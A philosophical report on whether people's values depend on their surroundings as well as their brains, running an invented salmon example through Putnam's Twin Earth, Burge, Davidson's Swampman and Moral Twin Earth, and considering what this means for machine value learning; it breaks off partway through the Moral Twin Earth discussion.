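# Do human values depend on the environment as well as the head, and what follows for value learning

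## What it means to ask where a person's values are

Content externalism is the view, in the philosophy of mind, that what a person's thought is about depends partly on the person's surroundings or history. Content internalists hold that it depends only on what is inside the person. The modern debate began with thought experiments that Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge published in the 1970s, and its usual examples are beliefs about things like water and arthritis. Values, like beliefs, are about something, so the same dispute arises over whether two people with identical brains could value different things.

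This report uses an invented example throughout. Mara lives beside a river where wild salmon spawn every autumn, and she wants them to survive. She does not fish, and she would want this even if nobody ever visited the river. Her twin, a molecule-for-molecule internal duplicate, lives on a distant planet beside a similar river and says the same words. The fish in the twin's river look and leap like salmon, and neither woman could tell the two kinds apart, but the twin's fish share no ancestor with any fish on Earth. Do Mara and her twin want the same thing?

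### What a value is, and what satisfies it

In ordinary speech, "value" can mean either the thing a person cares about or the caring itself. In the first sense, Mara's value is obviously in the river. Here the word is used in the second sense, to mean the attitude of caring about something lastingly and for its own sake.

The parts of that definition come from work on desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) calls a desire intrinsic when a person wants something at least partly for itself. For example, a father may want his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would otherwise lose sleep. A standing desire is one that a person has even while it plays no part in what she is thinking or doing. Mara's concern for the salmon is intrinsic, and it is standing because she still has it when she is asleep. The same entry describes the philosopher Agnieszka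 Jaworska's account of caring, on which someone who cares about another person acts for that person's good, keeps noticing how the person is faring, and feels fear or relief as things go badly or well. Mara acts, notices and feels in these ways towards the salmon, so her concern is more than a readiness to act.

The content of an attitude is what it is about. Mara might hope that the salmon will survive, believe it, or suppose it for the sake of argument, and these are different attitudes with the same content. Ludwig (1996) relies on this distinction in *Duplicating Thoughts*, which asks whether a chance duplicate of a person, exact to the subatomic particle, would share the person's thoughts. The content of a thought sets the conditions under which it is true or satisfied, and a separate feature makes it a belief or a desire. Philosophers disagree about what makes a thought a desire. On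 the most widely held theory, to desire that *p* is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring *p* about, while rival theories appeal to pleasure, apparent goodness, attention or learning. All of these theories leave open what determines *p*, so that question arises whichever theory is right.

On the standard view, which Farokhi Kakesh (2023) defends in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, a desire that *p* is satisfied exactly when *p* is true, whether or not the person feels satisfied. If Mara died happy, sure that the salmon were safe, an hour after the last one died, her desire would still be unsatisfied. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting What You Want*, think the standard view is too simple, because someone who wants to drink milk does not get what she wants from a glass of spoiled milk. Similarly, a few dozen salmon in a hatchery tank might not be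 what Mara had in mind. On both views, whether Mara's desire is satisfied depends on what happens in the world, not on how she feels.

Suppose a disease kills every salmon in Mara's river, and someone secretly restocks it with fish from the twin's planet without anyone noticing. If Mara wants the original lineage to survive, she has lost what she cared about, but if she wants fish that look and behave a certain way to keep coming up the river, nothing has gone wrong.

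### A question about dependence

Let *V* stand for what a person values, *B* for everything inside the person ("the brain", for short), and *E* for the person's surroundings, past ones included. There are then two proposals:

*V* = *g*(*B*)

*V* = *g*(*B*, *E*)

If the brain-alone formula is right, two people who match in *B* must match in *V*. If values depend on the brain and the environment together, a complete description of the brain can fail to determine what its owner values unless we add facts about *E*. Philosophers call the relation in these formulas supervenience. One set of facts supervenes on another when the first cannot differ unless the second does too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* uses supervenience to define both positions. Content internalism is the claim that a person's inner states, described without mentioning anything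 beyond the surface of the body, entirely determine the contents of the person's attitudes. Content externalism is the denial of that claim.

Content externalism only denies the brain-alone formula, so a single pair of people with the same *B* and a different *V* would be enough to refute the formula. This is why philosophers use twins as examples. A content externalist need not say that the brain matters little or that every value depends on the environment. Mara's wish to be free of pain, for instance, may well be just like her twin's.

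Many ordinary properties follow the second pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) imagines a forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* so well that the copy matches the original in every particle of pigment. The copy has the same shapes and colours, but it is still a forgery because El Greco did not paint it. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's example, the ink on a dollar bill fixes the printed shapes, but whether the bill is a real dollar depends on who printed it and where. Wanting the salmon to survive could be like the printed shapes or like being a real dollar. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* takes twin cases to suggest the latter for thoughts in general, whose content would then depend partly on the thinker's environment.

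One caution about the formulas is that some differences between Mara and her twin do not count against internalism. Mara wants the fish of *her* river to survive, and her twin is thinking of another river. But as Ludwig points out, a duplicate's thoughts about itself are about the duplicate, not the original, on any theory, including internalist ones. It seems fair to treat "my river" and "here" the same way. The remaining dispute is about the kind of fish each of them has in mind.

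The other caution is that a formula like this describes a pattern without explaining it. According to *Weak and Global Supervenience Are Useless*, one set of properties can be a function of another because the two are identical, because the dependence runs the opposite way, or because both depend on something else. Anyone who argues for *V* = *g*(*B*, *E*) therefore still has to say which part of *E* helps determine a person's values. Ludwig distinguishes three candidates: the thinker's past dealings with things (historical externalism), the way other speakers use the words (social externalism), and the thinker's present environment (synchronic externalism). These views can give different answers about the same case. If someone moved Mara to the twin's planet overnight, her value would still concern salmon the next morning on the historical view, but on the synchronic view it might already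 concern the fish in front of her.

### Four claims that sound alike

"Surroundings matter to values" can mean that surroundings cause people to have the values they have. It can mean that surroundings determine what those values are about, or that some of the surroundings are literally part of the values. It can also mean that the surroundings hold information that anyone would need to predict what a person will value later. People easily shift from one of these meanings to another.

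It is not in dispute that a person's environment helps cause their values. In the encyclopedia entry on desire, Ben wants the Columbus Blue Jackets, an ice hockey team, to win for the sake of their winning alone, and nobody is born with that desire. If Mara had grown up in a desert town instead of beside a river, she might have come to care about tortoises. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that, similarly, interacting with AI systems helps to construct users' preferences as well as reveal them.

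A content internalist can accept all of this, because these causes may affect values by shaping the brain. If we leave genes aside, we can write *B* = *h*(*E*), where *h* is the long process by which a life's surroundings form a brain. Then *V* = *g*(*h*(*E*)). A different upbringing would have produced different values, but two people who arrived at the same brain by different routes would share all their values. The twin case excludes this kind of influence by holding the brain fixed, so any remaining difference in the two women's values cannot have come through the brain. Content externalists argue for a dependence on the environment that holds, in Ludwig's phrase, "not just causally".

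Even if the river's fish determine what Mara's value is about, the value itself can be entirely inside her. The standard comparison is sunburn, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* takes from the philosopher Donald Davidson. A burn is sunburn only if the sun produced it, so an exactly similar burn with another cause isn't sunburn. The sunburn is still on the skin, even though the sun is 150 million kilometres away.

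The claim that part of a value is outside the person requires a further view, the extended mind, which holds that objects beyond the body can be literal parts of a person's mental states. The best-known example is Otto, introduced by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers in 1998. Otto has early Alzheimer's disease and keeps a museum's address in a notebook. On the usual reading of the argument, the sentence in the notebook is one of his beliefs. A notebook of Mara's commitments might likewise be a candidate for part of her values. Critics reply that an object can support a mental state, or interact with it constantly, without being part of it. For example, Mara's alarm clock wakes her for the dawn fish count, but nobody considers the clock part of her devotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats content externalism and the extended mind as logically independent, and philosophers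 often accept one and reject the other.

The claim about information concerns the future. Suppose that next year a company proposes a dam downstream, Mara joins the campaign against it, and she comes to care, for its own sake, about the town that campaigned with her. A scan of her brain today might show how she would respond to a dam, but not that one is coming. This is compatible with the brain-alone formula, because her values next year may be a function of her brain next year, which will depend on what she encounters in the meantime. Content externalism could hold even for someone whose values will never change again and are therefore easy to predict.

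The causal claim does not establish the claim about information either. Children need food to grow their adult teeth, but a dentist learns nothing about how many will come in from knowing what a child eats. Surroundings could likewise be necessary for values to develop while making little difference to which values develop, or they could shape values early and then stop. We need evidence about how people change to determine whether their surroundings keep supplying information that was not already in them.

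### Other debates under the same name

The word "externalism" adds to the confusion, because philosophers also call the extended mind "vehicle externalism", where a vehicle is whatever physically carries a content. Jutronić (2024), in *How is Content Externalism Characterized by Vehicle Externalists*, calls content externalism "what-externalism" and vehicle externalism "how-externalism". She finds that extended-mind theorists describe content externalism as "passive" and "merely causal", among other labels. "Merely causal" is misleading, because the twin case is designed to set aside any effects the surroundings have on the brain.

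*Minds and Morals* (Sawyer 2014) separates two further debates in ethics from the one about content. The first is about moral motivation. Suppose Tomas, a neighbour of Mara's, sincerely says that it would be wrong to let the salmon die out but feels no desire to do anything about it. Motivational externalists think he can coherently make this moral judgement while lacking the desire that usually goes with it. Motivational internalists hold that a moral judgement by its nature brings some motivation, even if laziness or depression can outweigh or defeat it. They have to say that Tomas either has a faint motive he isn't showing or is only reporting what other people call wrong.

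The second debate is about what gives a person a reason to act. Does Tomas have a reason to fence his cattle out of the stream if he does not care about the fish? The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that reasons depend on the agent's psychology. Harrison and Craig (1998) summarise his view in *Internal and external reasons* as holding that the requirements of justice give me a reason only if I happen to want to be just. Externalists about reasons deny that reasons must depend on the agent's psychology in this way.

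Neither debate depends on which fish are in the river. One could agree with Williams that Mara's reasons come from her desires and still hold that the river helps determine what those desires are about. Sawyer does think content externalism bears on ethics. If people can make moral judgements with concepts they only partly grasp, then a full grasp might guarantee motivation while a partial one allows for someone like Tomas. This is a substantive argument that doesn't rely on the shared name.

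### What this has to do with value learning

Value learning means having a machine infer from evidence what people value, instead of giving it a fixed list. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) announced an early statement of the idea by Nate Soares. He worried that a very capable machine would do what it was programmed to do, which might poorly match what its makers intended.

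In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues start from a list of labels for the values that matter in some setting. Their algorithms learn from demonstrations and from comparisons between courses of action how well each option accords with each value, and how much weight a given person puts on each value. They tried the method on simulated firefighters and on drivers choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's. Developers of language models more often train on people's preferences between answers, and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises them for using preferences as a substitute for values.

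All of these methods take their evidence from people, and the two formulas differ on how much that evidence can establish. Chalmers (2025) raises the issue for machines in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*: if content externalism is true, reading an AI system's goals requires facts about its environment as well as its internal workings. The same goes for a person. Scans of Mara and her twin would be identical, so a machine working from the scan alone would have to give the same answer for both. If the two women want different things, that answer would be wrong about at least one of them, unless it was vague enough to cover either fish. An observer on the riverbank would have some of the missing facts, but a copy of Mara running on a computer might have no river in its environment.

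## The case that what a person values depends on their surroundings

The twin cases that content externalists use against the brain-alone formula go back to Hilary Putnam, whose own subject was the meaning of words.

### Twin Earth

Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, argues that two assumptions philosophers had long made about meaning cannot both be true. The first is that knowing what a word means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The second is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. If both were true, two speakers in the same psychological state would have to use a word for the same things, and he thinks he can describe two speakers who don't.

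Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like ours. Its rivers and lakes hold a liquid that nobody could tell from water at normal temperatures and pressures, but the liquid is not H2O. Its chemical formula is long and complicated, so Putnam shortens it to XYZ. The inhabitants speak English and call the liquid "water". Visitors from Earth would at first assume that the word meant the same on both planets. After analysing a sample, they would report that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ.

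In 1750, nobody on either planet knew the chemistry of what they called "water". Putnam imagines a typical English speaker of the time, Oscar, and a counterpart on Twin Earth with the same feelings, thoughts and inner monologue. Putnam holds that Oscar's word "water" was already true of H2O, and his counterpart's was true of XYZ. Since the two men were in the same psychological state, that state cannot have determined what their words were true of.

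Putnam argues that "water" had this precise extension even before anyone had heard of molecules, and he starts from how people explain such words. Someone points at a glass and says "this is water", meaning the word to cover whatever is the same liquid as most of the stuff that people around her call "water". If the glass turns out to contain gin, she will take the explanation back. Whether two samples are the same liquid is a scientific question that may take a long time to answer. So if a traveller had handed Oscar a glass of XYZ, he might well have called it water, and he would have been wrong.

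Saul Kripke, who developed a similar theory at about the same time, argued that a word can refer to things that its users describe wrongly. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) recounts an example in which we discover that tigers only appeared to be striped and four-legged, and "tiger" still refers to them. Mara might likewise believe, falsely, that salmon keep feeding as they swim upriver to spawn, and she would still be talking about salmon. On Putnam's account, her word covers fish of the same kind as the ones she and her neighbours call "salmon", while her twin's word covers the other kind.

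### From words to wants

Putnam did not conclude that Oscar and his counterpart have different thoughts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge soon noticed that what is true of meanings extends to the contents of attitudes. In *Other Bodies*, Burge has Adam and his twin each say that they hope there is some water within twenty miles. Adam hopes that there is water nearby, and his twin hopes that there is "twater", Burge's name for XYZ. For desires, we can set out the argument like this:

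1. Adam's word "water" is true only of H2O, and his twin's word is true only of XYZ.
2. Each of them can use the word to say correctly what he wants.
3. So only H2O satisfies Adam's desire, and only XYZ satisfies his twin's.
4. Desires that different things would satisfy have different contents.
5. Adam and his twin are the same inside.
6. So what is inside a person does not determine the contents of all that person's desires.

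Step 2 extends the argument from language to the mind. Davidson does the same in *Knowing One's Own Mind*, arguing that if people can usually express their thoughts correctly in words, then events and objects outside them help to identify their desires and intentions as well as their beliefs. Anyone who rejects this step would have to say that Adam cannot tell us what he wants in plain English.

Step 5 isn't strictly true of water, because human bodies are full of it. Burge suggests switching to something Adam does not ingest, such as aluminium or elms. The example of Mara and her twin also avoids the problem if neither has ever eaten the fish.

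Burge also considers a simple way to explain such cases away. Suppose Alfred believes that the apple in front of him is wholesome, and we swap it for one that looks the same but is rotten inside. His belief about the first apple is true and his belief about the second is false, yet Burge agrees that Alfred thinks the same thing both times and applies it to different apples. Perhaps Adam and his twin also share a single desire, for the watery stuff *around here*. Putnam encouraged this reading by calling "water" indexical, like "here" or "now", whose reference changes with the place or time of speaking. Burge replies that "water" does not work that way. An astronaut who has just landed on Twin Earth and asks for water is asking for H2O, whatever the local liquid is. Content internalists can accept the difference between Mara's "my river" and her twin's, but if Burge is right, the difference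 between Adam and his twin is of another kind.

Water is a poor example of a value, though. When Adam is thirsty, he wants water to quench his thirst, and XYZ would do that equally well. Putnam mentions a better example in passing. Most people with a gold wedding ring care that it really is gold and doesn't just look like it. Someone whose ring is only gilded hasn't got what she wanted, even if she never finds out.

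Mara's concern for the salmon seems closer to the ring than to the drink, since she wants them to survive for their own sake. If she learned that the river had been secretly restocked, she would probably say that the new fish were not the ones she cared about. Her twin, in the mirror-image situation, would say the same words about salmon from Earth, so each woman would be rejecting the fish that the other wants to save. But a neighbour who only enjoys seeing big fish leap every autumn would not mind the restocking, and we have no reason to think that he and his twin value different things. The argument therefore applies to people who care about a kind of thing as such.

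### Does the lookalike count as the real thing?

Step 1 assumes that XYZ isn't water. In *Other Bodies*, Burge declines to argue for this because he thinks it is more obvious than any argument for it could be. Davidson is less sure. He accepts Putnam's general conclusion, but notes that someone could insist that "water" also applies to stuff similar enough that it is odourless and people can drink it, swim in it and sail on it.

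Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, later put the question to 600 people recruited online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Each participant read one story, about water, gold or tigers. Among those who read about a liquid just like Putnam's, 25% gave the standard philosophical answer that it is not water, and 21% said it is. The other 54% preferred a statement that the liquid is water in one sense but not truly water at all in another. This was also the most popular answer for gold (68%) and tigers (42%). When the liquid neither looked like water nor was drinkable, 81% said simply that it was not water, so appearances affected people's answers.

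Another of their experiments was about salmon. Participants read that a laboratory had modified the genes of some salmon so that they grew all year round, and that the fish were otherwise observably the same as ordinary salmon. Both groups tested, 150 people online and 193 graduate students from elite American universities, were more willing to call these fish salmon when the story was about a farmers' market than when it was about a research laboratory. Putnam (1982) had already made a similar point about translation in *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*. He wrote that whether he would treat a Twin Earth speaker's "water" as the same word as ours depends on why he is translating.

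Tobia and colleagues think the most natural reading of these results is that we classify things by two separate sets of criteria, one for how they look and behave and one for what underlies this. But *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) reports an online experiment, also with 600 participants, that tried three types of question and did not find the pattern we would expect if these terms had two senses. Its results fit the older view that only the underlying nature counts. The results may differ partly because the questions were worded differently. Tobia and colleagues offered participants a long statement about what it "really means" to be water, and they consider whether people who chose it meant only that one could loosely call the liquid "water". They think this is unlikely, because people accept similar statements about other cases, such as mothers who do not care for their children,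 where both senses seem literal.

If "salmon" does have two senses, "I want the salmon to survive" can express two different desires, and Mara and her twin might share only one of them. This would make it harder to know which value a person has. Content externalists would lose some of their examples but keep their conclusion, which needs only one case in which twins differ. Also, participants in these experiments judged whether a sample belonged to a kind, not whether someone who cared about that kind had got what she wanted.

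Some critics dispute the chemistry and biology rather than the survey results. *Water is not H2O* questions the assumption that everyday kinds line up with scientific ones. In a study by the psychologist Barbara Malt that Tobia and colleagues cite, people estimated that tea is 91% H2O and salt water only 83%, although we call salt water "water" and don't call tea that. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that Putnam cannot support his verdict on Twin Earth unless he accepts, as Kripke did, that each kind has an essence that its members could not lack. Mara's fish may be a stronger example than water, because biologists generally group animals by descent, so a fish with no ancestors on Earth would not count as a salmon however much it resembled one.

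Philosophers disagree about what happens when a supposed kind turns out not to be one. If the fish in Mara's river belonged to several unrelated species, some would say that her word "salmon" was true of nothing and that her thoughts about salmon lacked the content she took them to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that others think a word can still apply after such a discovery. Putnam argued that if cats proved to be automata, "cat" would still apply to the things we have called cats all along. On that view, Mara would still care about the fish in her river and would have learned something surprising about them.

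### Half-understood words

Burge's best-known argument draws on a fact about language that Putnam called the division of linguistic labour, rather than on hidden chemistry. Putnam says that he cannot tell an elm from a beech, and that his concept of one is exactly the same as his concept of the other. He still means elms when he says "elm", because he relies on other speakers who can tell the trees apart. Similarly, some people wear gold rings, some sell them, and a few can test whether a ring is really gold. Putnam thinks philosophers have treated words too much like hammers, which one person can use, when many words are more like steamships, which take several people to operate.

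Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, describes a patient who has had arthritis for years and knows many ordinary truths about it, but wrongly believes it has spread to his thigh. When his doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, he accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his leg. Burge then imagines that the patient had lived a physically identical life in a community where doctors and dictionaries used "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. In that community the word does not mean arthritis, and it is hard to see how else the patient could have acquired the concept. Burge concludes that the patient would have no beliefs about arthritis there. His body, sensations and behaviour are the same in both stories, so the difference in what he thinks must come from how other people use the word.

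The patient's desires would differ too. Suppose he leaves money in his will to find a cure for arthritis. A cure for inflamed joints would give him all he wanted in the actual community, but only part of it in the imagined one.

The argument also applies to many things that a society defines. For example, suppose Ines wants her country to become a democracy and thinks that any country with regular elections is one. The people she learned the word from use it only for countries where the opposition is free to campaign and could win. Her government now holds an election with its main opponents in prison, and Ines is delighted. On Burge's view, she does not yet have what she wants, but she would have it if everyone around her had used "democracy" for any system with regular elections, even if Ines herself had been exactly the same. Wanting a fair wage could work the same way if "fair wage" has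 an established use, such as a wage that covers a family's rent and food, and a worker thinks it just means the going rate. But "fair" is also a moral word, and philosophers disagree about how moral words get their meaning.

Burge's view is plausible largely because of how people respond to correction. When a friend explains the word to Ines, she may say "Then we aren't a democracy yet", much as the patient gave up his belief about his thigh. But she may also say "Call it what you like. I wanted elections, and now we have them." In that case, elections seem to be what she valued all along.

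Davidson doubts that people's thoughts follow the public meanings of their words as closely as Burge supposes. He used to believe that calcium deposits caused all arthritis. If he and a better-informed friend had both said then that Carl had arthritis, we would normally report that they believed the same thing. But someone passing this on to a doctor might have to add that Davidson thought arthritis must come from calcium deposits, and Davidson takes this to show that the simple report was not quite right. Burge can answer, as Davidson admits, that the report was true but misleading. With values, a person's own response to correction seems a better guide to what they want than other people's reports. If Ines would accept the correction, she means to want whatever "democracy" really stands for, and how people around her use the word then helps to settle what that is.

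The philosopher Åsa Wikforss raises a different objection, that the patient may be mistaken about medicine and not about a word. The imagined community could be our own in the future, after doctors have discovered that arthritis affects ligaments too. The two communities would then have different theories of one disease, and the patient would be thinking about the same disease in both. In *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, Sawyer (2003) replies that Burge is entitled to stipulate that, in the actual community, the word applies only to ailments of the joints. People there might be unable to tell whether the patient or their own theory was wrong, but that is a limit on what they know. The reply works for arthritis but is less convincing for political values, because two countries that apply "democracy" to different systems may well be disagreeing about what democracy is. Ines could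 then want the same thing in either country.

This kind of argument can work even when the person understands the word. Sawyer points to a later thought experiment of Burge's about a man who fully understands how people use the word "sofa" but begins to suspect, wrongly, that sofas are really works of art or religious objects. In the alternative story, the objects that look like sofas really are works of art or religious objects and would collapse if anyone sat on them, so his counterpart's suspicion is right and concerns a different sort of thing. Burge thinks he can adapt this to any substantive notion that applies to physical objects, events, stuffs or properties.

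In the sofa case, experts can also be wrong. They define "sofa" by reflecting on clear examples, and their definition may fit those examples badly. If the same holds for "democracy", a government could not give Ines what she wants just by having its experts redefine the word.

### Creatures without a past

The arguments so far depend on our judgments about imaginary cases, which may be unreliable. Davidson thinks he can do without those judgments. In his view, causal contact connects thoughts and words to things. If only sightings of the moon cause someone to accept a sentence, the sentence probably means something like "there's the moon". A person can learn the word "moon" without seeing the moon, but Davidson holds that all thought and language must have a foundation in such direct contact, because otherwise nobody could find out what anyone else thinks or means.

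Davidson tells one science-fiction story to show what his view implies. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to greet Davidson's friends, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy. Davidson points out that Swampman cannot recognise anyone, because he has never met anyone. He also says he does not see how Swampman could mean anything by the sounds he makes or have any thoughts.

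On Davidson's view, a state of mind can be about something only if it has the right sort of history. Swampman has no history, so none of his states is about anything. Since a value has to be about something, Swampman values nothing when he first appears, although he exactly matches a man who valued a great deal. This goes well beyond Twin Earth, where both people have values and differ only in what those values are about. A duplicate of Mara that formed from river mist would walk the bank at dawn and count the fish, but on this view it would not care about salmon. Davidson adds in a footnote that an accidental or artificial creature could think, and that Swampman only needs time to acquire a history. The duplicate might come to care about the salmon after spending some time with them.

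Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed detailed theories in which the content of a mental state depends on its history. Millikan starts from biological functions. A heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping blood helped earlier hearts to be passed on. She explains what inner states are about in a similar way. When a small dark thing flies past a frog, a state in the frog's brain makes its tongue shoot out. That state is about food because catching food explains why frogs still have the mechanism. On her theory, a desire's function is to help bring about its own satisfaction.

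Evolution did not prepare anyone to want democracy, but Millikan can allow for such desires because, on her view, an evolved mechanism can give new functions to the states it produces. A chameleon's skin can have the function of matching a patterned carpet that no chameleon has sat on before, because the mechanism's function is to match the background. In *On Swampkinds*, she discusses Davidson's story and her own earlier example of a double that forms when randomly moving molecules happen to come together. She denies that such a double would have beliefs, intentions or hopes, because it lacks the evolutionary history that would give its states their functions.

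Dretske thinks the history that matters most is the individual's own learning. Suppose a state in an animal's brain reliably occurs when food is near, and the animal learns to approach because the state carries that information. The state then acquires the function of indicating food. On his account, a basic desire is a desire for whatever it makes rewarding. If an animal's hunger makes food strengthen the behaviour that led to it, hunger is a desire for food. Two animals with identical brains could therefore want different things if they had learned from different rewards.

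The obvious objection is that Swampman surely wants things. Ludwig thinks our intuitions do not support Davidson's verdict at all. Swampman clearly remembers nothing, but it doesn't follow that he means nothing by "house". If learning a word just causes us to have certain dispositions, Swampman already has them. Ludwig then supposes that he himself is the duplicate and came into existence a moment ago. He would be wrong about having colleagues and a deadline, but he finds it easy to conceive of himself sitting there trying to think of something clever to say. Readers who try this will probably find that their wants seem to survive too.

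Tappenden (2016), in *Against Semantic Externalism and Zombies*, describes another reply that a content internalist could make. If a person's brain were replaced with an exact duplicate that had formed by accident, the person would go on speaking and acting as before. If the point of attributing content is to explain behaviour, it seems arbitrary to attribute content to the original brain but not to the duplicate.

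Defenders of historical theories can reply that they are explaining what desires are in the creatures that actually have them, just as nobody tests a theory of what hearts are for by asking about a heart that formed by chance. This seems a fair answer to the charge that the theories conflict with ordinary ways of talking. It is weaker against Ludwig, whose example appeals to what each of us can imagine from the inside. But content externalism in general does not require denying that Swampman has values. Someone who thinks that content depends on the present environment can say that Swampman has thoughts as soon as he appears, and still hold that Mara and her twin want different fish to survive.

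### Attachments, kinds and pains

Many of the things people care about most are particular people and places. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, observes that, as we ordinarily understand jealousy, you can only be jealous of someone who exists. Loving a sister seems similar. On the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls singular content externalism, which thought a person has depends partly on the object it is about. People can therefore be mistaken about what they are thinking. A widower devoted to a pen friend whom a fraudster invented certainly feels something, but his devotion is not about anyone.

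A content internalist might reply that a name stands for a description in the person's head, such as "the woman I grew up with". Kripke's best-known case against this idea concerns the logician Kurt Gödel. Suppose all you believe about Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but a man called Schmidt actually proved it. Kripke thought it obvious that when you say "Gödel" you are talking about Gödel, not Schmidt, because the name reached you through a chain of speakers that leads back to Gödel.

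In 2004 Edouard Machery and colleagues gave versions of this story to about 70 undergraduates at Rutgers University in New Jersey and the University of Hong Kong. The American students gave Kripke's answer a little over half of the time and the Hong Kong students about a third of the time, and later studies have found the same difference. Kripke's answer is therefore not obvious to everyone, but this matters less for love and attachment than for talk about famous strangers, because people usually know a sister or a home river through years of contact rather than through a single fact.

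Concern for natural kinds is less common, but it includes much of nature conservation and the wish for a ring of real gold. Burge's argument applies to a wider range of values, including democracy, citizenship, marriage and a university degree, at least for people who would accept correction about what these words mean.

None of this seems to apply to wanting a pain to stop. A Twin Earth case needs something that resembles the real thing but isn't it, and as Kripke pointed out, whatever feels like pain is pain. What Burge's patient wants when he hopes for a cure for arthritis depends on how the people around him use the word, but he has the same aches in both communities, and the same wish that his thigh would stop hurting. Only the historical theories put that wish in doubt. They seem to imply that a newly formed Swampman who put his hand in a fire would not want the pain to stop, which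 is hard to believe.

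## Whether moral words get their meaning from the world

Ines wants her country to be a democracy and its wages to be fair. Other people could explain to her what "democracy" means, but it is less clear what determines the meaning of "fair". If the word works like "water", something outside Ines determines which wages would satisfy her desire, and she and everyone she knows could be wrong about which. If it doesn't, we may learn little from Twin Earth about the values that people state in words such as "good", "just" and "cruel".

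Some values that sound moral don't depend on whether moral words get their meaning from the world. Someone can want men and women to get equal pay without caring whether it counts as fair. Ines wants fairness itself, so if a friend convinced her that equal pay was unfair in some trade, she would stop wanting it there.

### Goodness as something to discover

In the early twentieth century the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that nobody can define "good" in terms a scientist could use. If "good" meant "pleasant", anyone who understood both words would know that everything pleasant is good, just as they know that bachelors are unmarried. Yet a person who understands both words can still sensibly ask whether everything pleasant is good. The philosopher Tristram McPherson counts this argument as one of the two most influential challenges to realist accounts of what moral words mean.

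Putnam's work on "water" suggested a reply. In 1750 people could sensibly have asked whether water was H2O, even though it was. Goodness might likewise be a natural property, of the kind psychologists and historians study, even though no dictionary definition reveals it. *How to Be a Moral Realist* (Boyd, 1988) builds a theory on this idea. For Boyd, a moral realist thinks that moral statements are true or false, that their truth is largely independent of anyone's opinions, and that ordinary moral reasoning is a fairly reliable way of finding out which are true.

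Boyd starts from an account of reference in which a word refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. For gold, these mechanisms include tests that work in easy cases, true beliefs that people pass on, and deference to experts. Boyd says that the property then *regulates* the use of the word. People can make large mistakes about a subject and still refer to the properties involved. Physicists before Einstein were badly wrong about space and time, but in Boyd's view they were still talking about mass and energy.

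Boyd proposes that the word "good" is regulated by a cluster of things that meet important human needs, such as friendship, control over one's own life, cooperation, recreation and art. He thinks these goods tend to occur together because each helps to sustain the others and because arrangements like democracy and access to education support them all. He compares goodness to health, which no single measurement defines. He counts an action or policy as good to the extent that it promotes these goods or the arrangements that hold them together.

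On this view, people learn about goodness partly by trying things. Boyd thinks nobody could have understood how democracy supports the other goods, or fully understood what was wrong with slavery, until a few limited democracies existed.

Boyd argues that human needs have shaped moral talk, even though most people have probably believed that morality comes from God. He compares these people to biologists before Darwin, who thought God had designed every species and still learned a great deal about plants and animals. Sixteenth-century Europeans spoke of the divine right of kings, but Boyd argues that claiming this right could have helped the kings only if talk of rights was often enough about things their subjects needed too.

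Boyd's theory is mainly about "good", and he treats justice as something to derive from it. If "fair" works similarly, Ines wants whatever property regulates the use of that word in her community, even if neither she nor her neighbours can describe it.

### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons published Moral Twin Earth, a variation on Putnam's story, to show that moral words do not get their meaning from the world in this way. Their 1996 paper, *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, retells the story with Martians.

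For the sake of argument, they grant Boyd more than they believe. They assume that all human beings would arrive at the same moral theory if they reasoned as well as possible, that this theory is consequentialist (the right act is the one with the best results), and that the property it describes regulates our word "right". They then imagine a planet much like ours whose inhabitants also use "right" to judge actions and decide what to do. The inhabitants' best reasoning would lead them to a theory based on duties, on which some acts are wrong however good the results, and a different property regulates their word.

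A traveller from Earth says it is right to break a promise to a dying man if his money would do more good elsewhere. A local says it is not right. On Boyd's theory, as Horgan and Timmons understand it, the two speakers use "right" to refer to different properties, so both may be telling the truth. The same could happen if two people argued over whether "the president" is corrupt when one meant France's president and the other meant Brazil's.

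For water, this is the right result. Once the visitors in Putnam's story learn that the lakes of Twin Earth hold XYZ, they have nothing left to argue about. But Horgan and Timmons think the traveller and the local really do disagree. If the two peoples learned each other's languages, they would translate each other's moral words in the obvious way and go on debating. Horgan and Timmons conclude that Boyd has tied the meaning of "right" too closely to the standards one group happens to have. They compare this to denying that Martians have beliefs because Martian psychology differs from ours in some details.

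They think similar cases probably exist on Earth. Putnam once described a disagreement with his colleague Robert Nozick, who thought it wrong for governments to spend money on welfare or even on public schools. Both men had thought hard about the question and knew the relevant facts. If different properties regulated their moral words, Boyd would have to say that they were talking past each other. But Boyd has an answer to this case, because he thinks a word's reference depends on how a whole community uses it, and Putnam and Nozick belonged to the same community.

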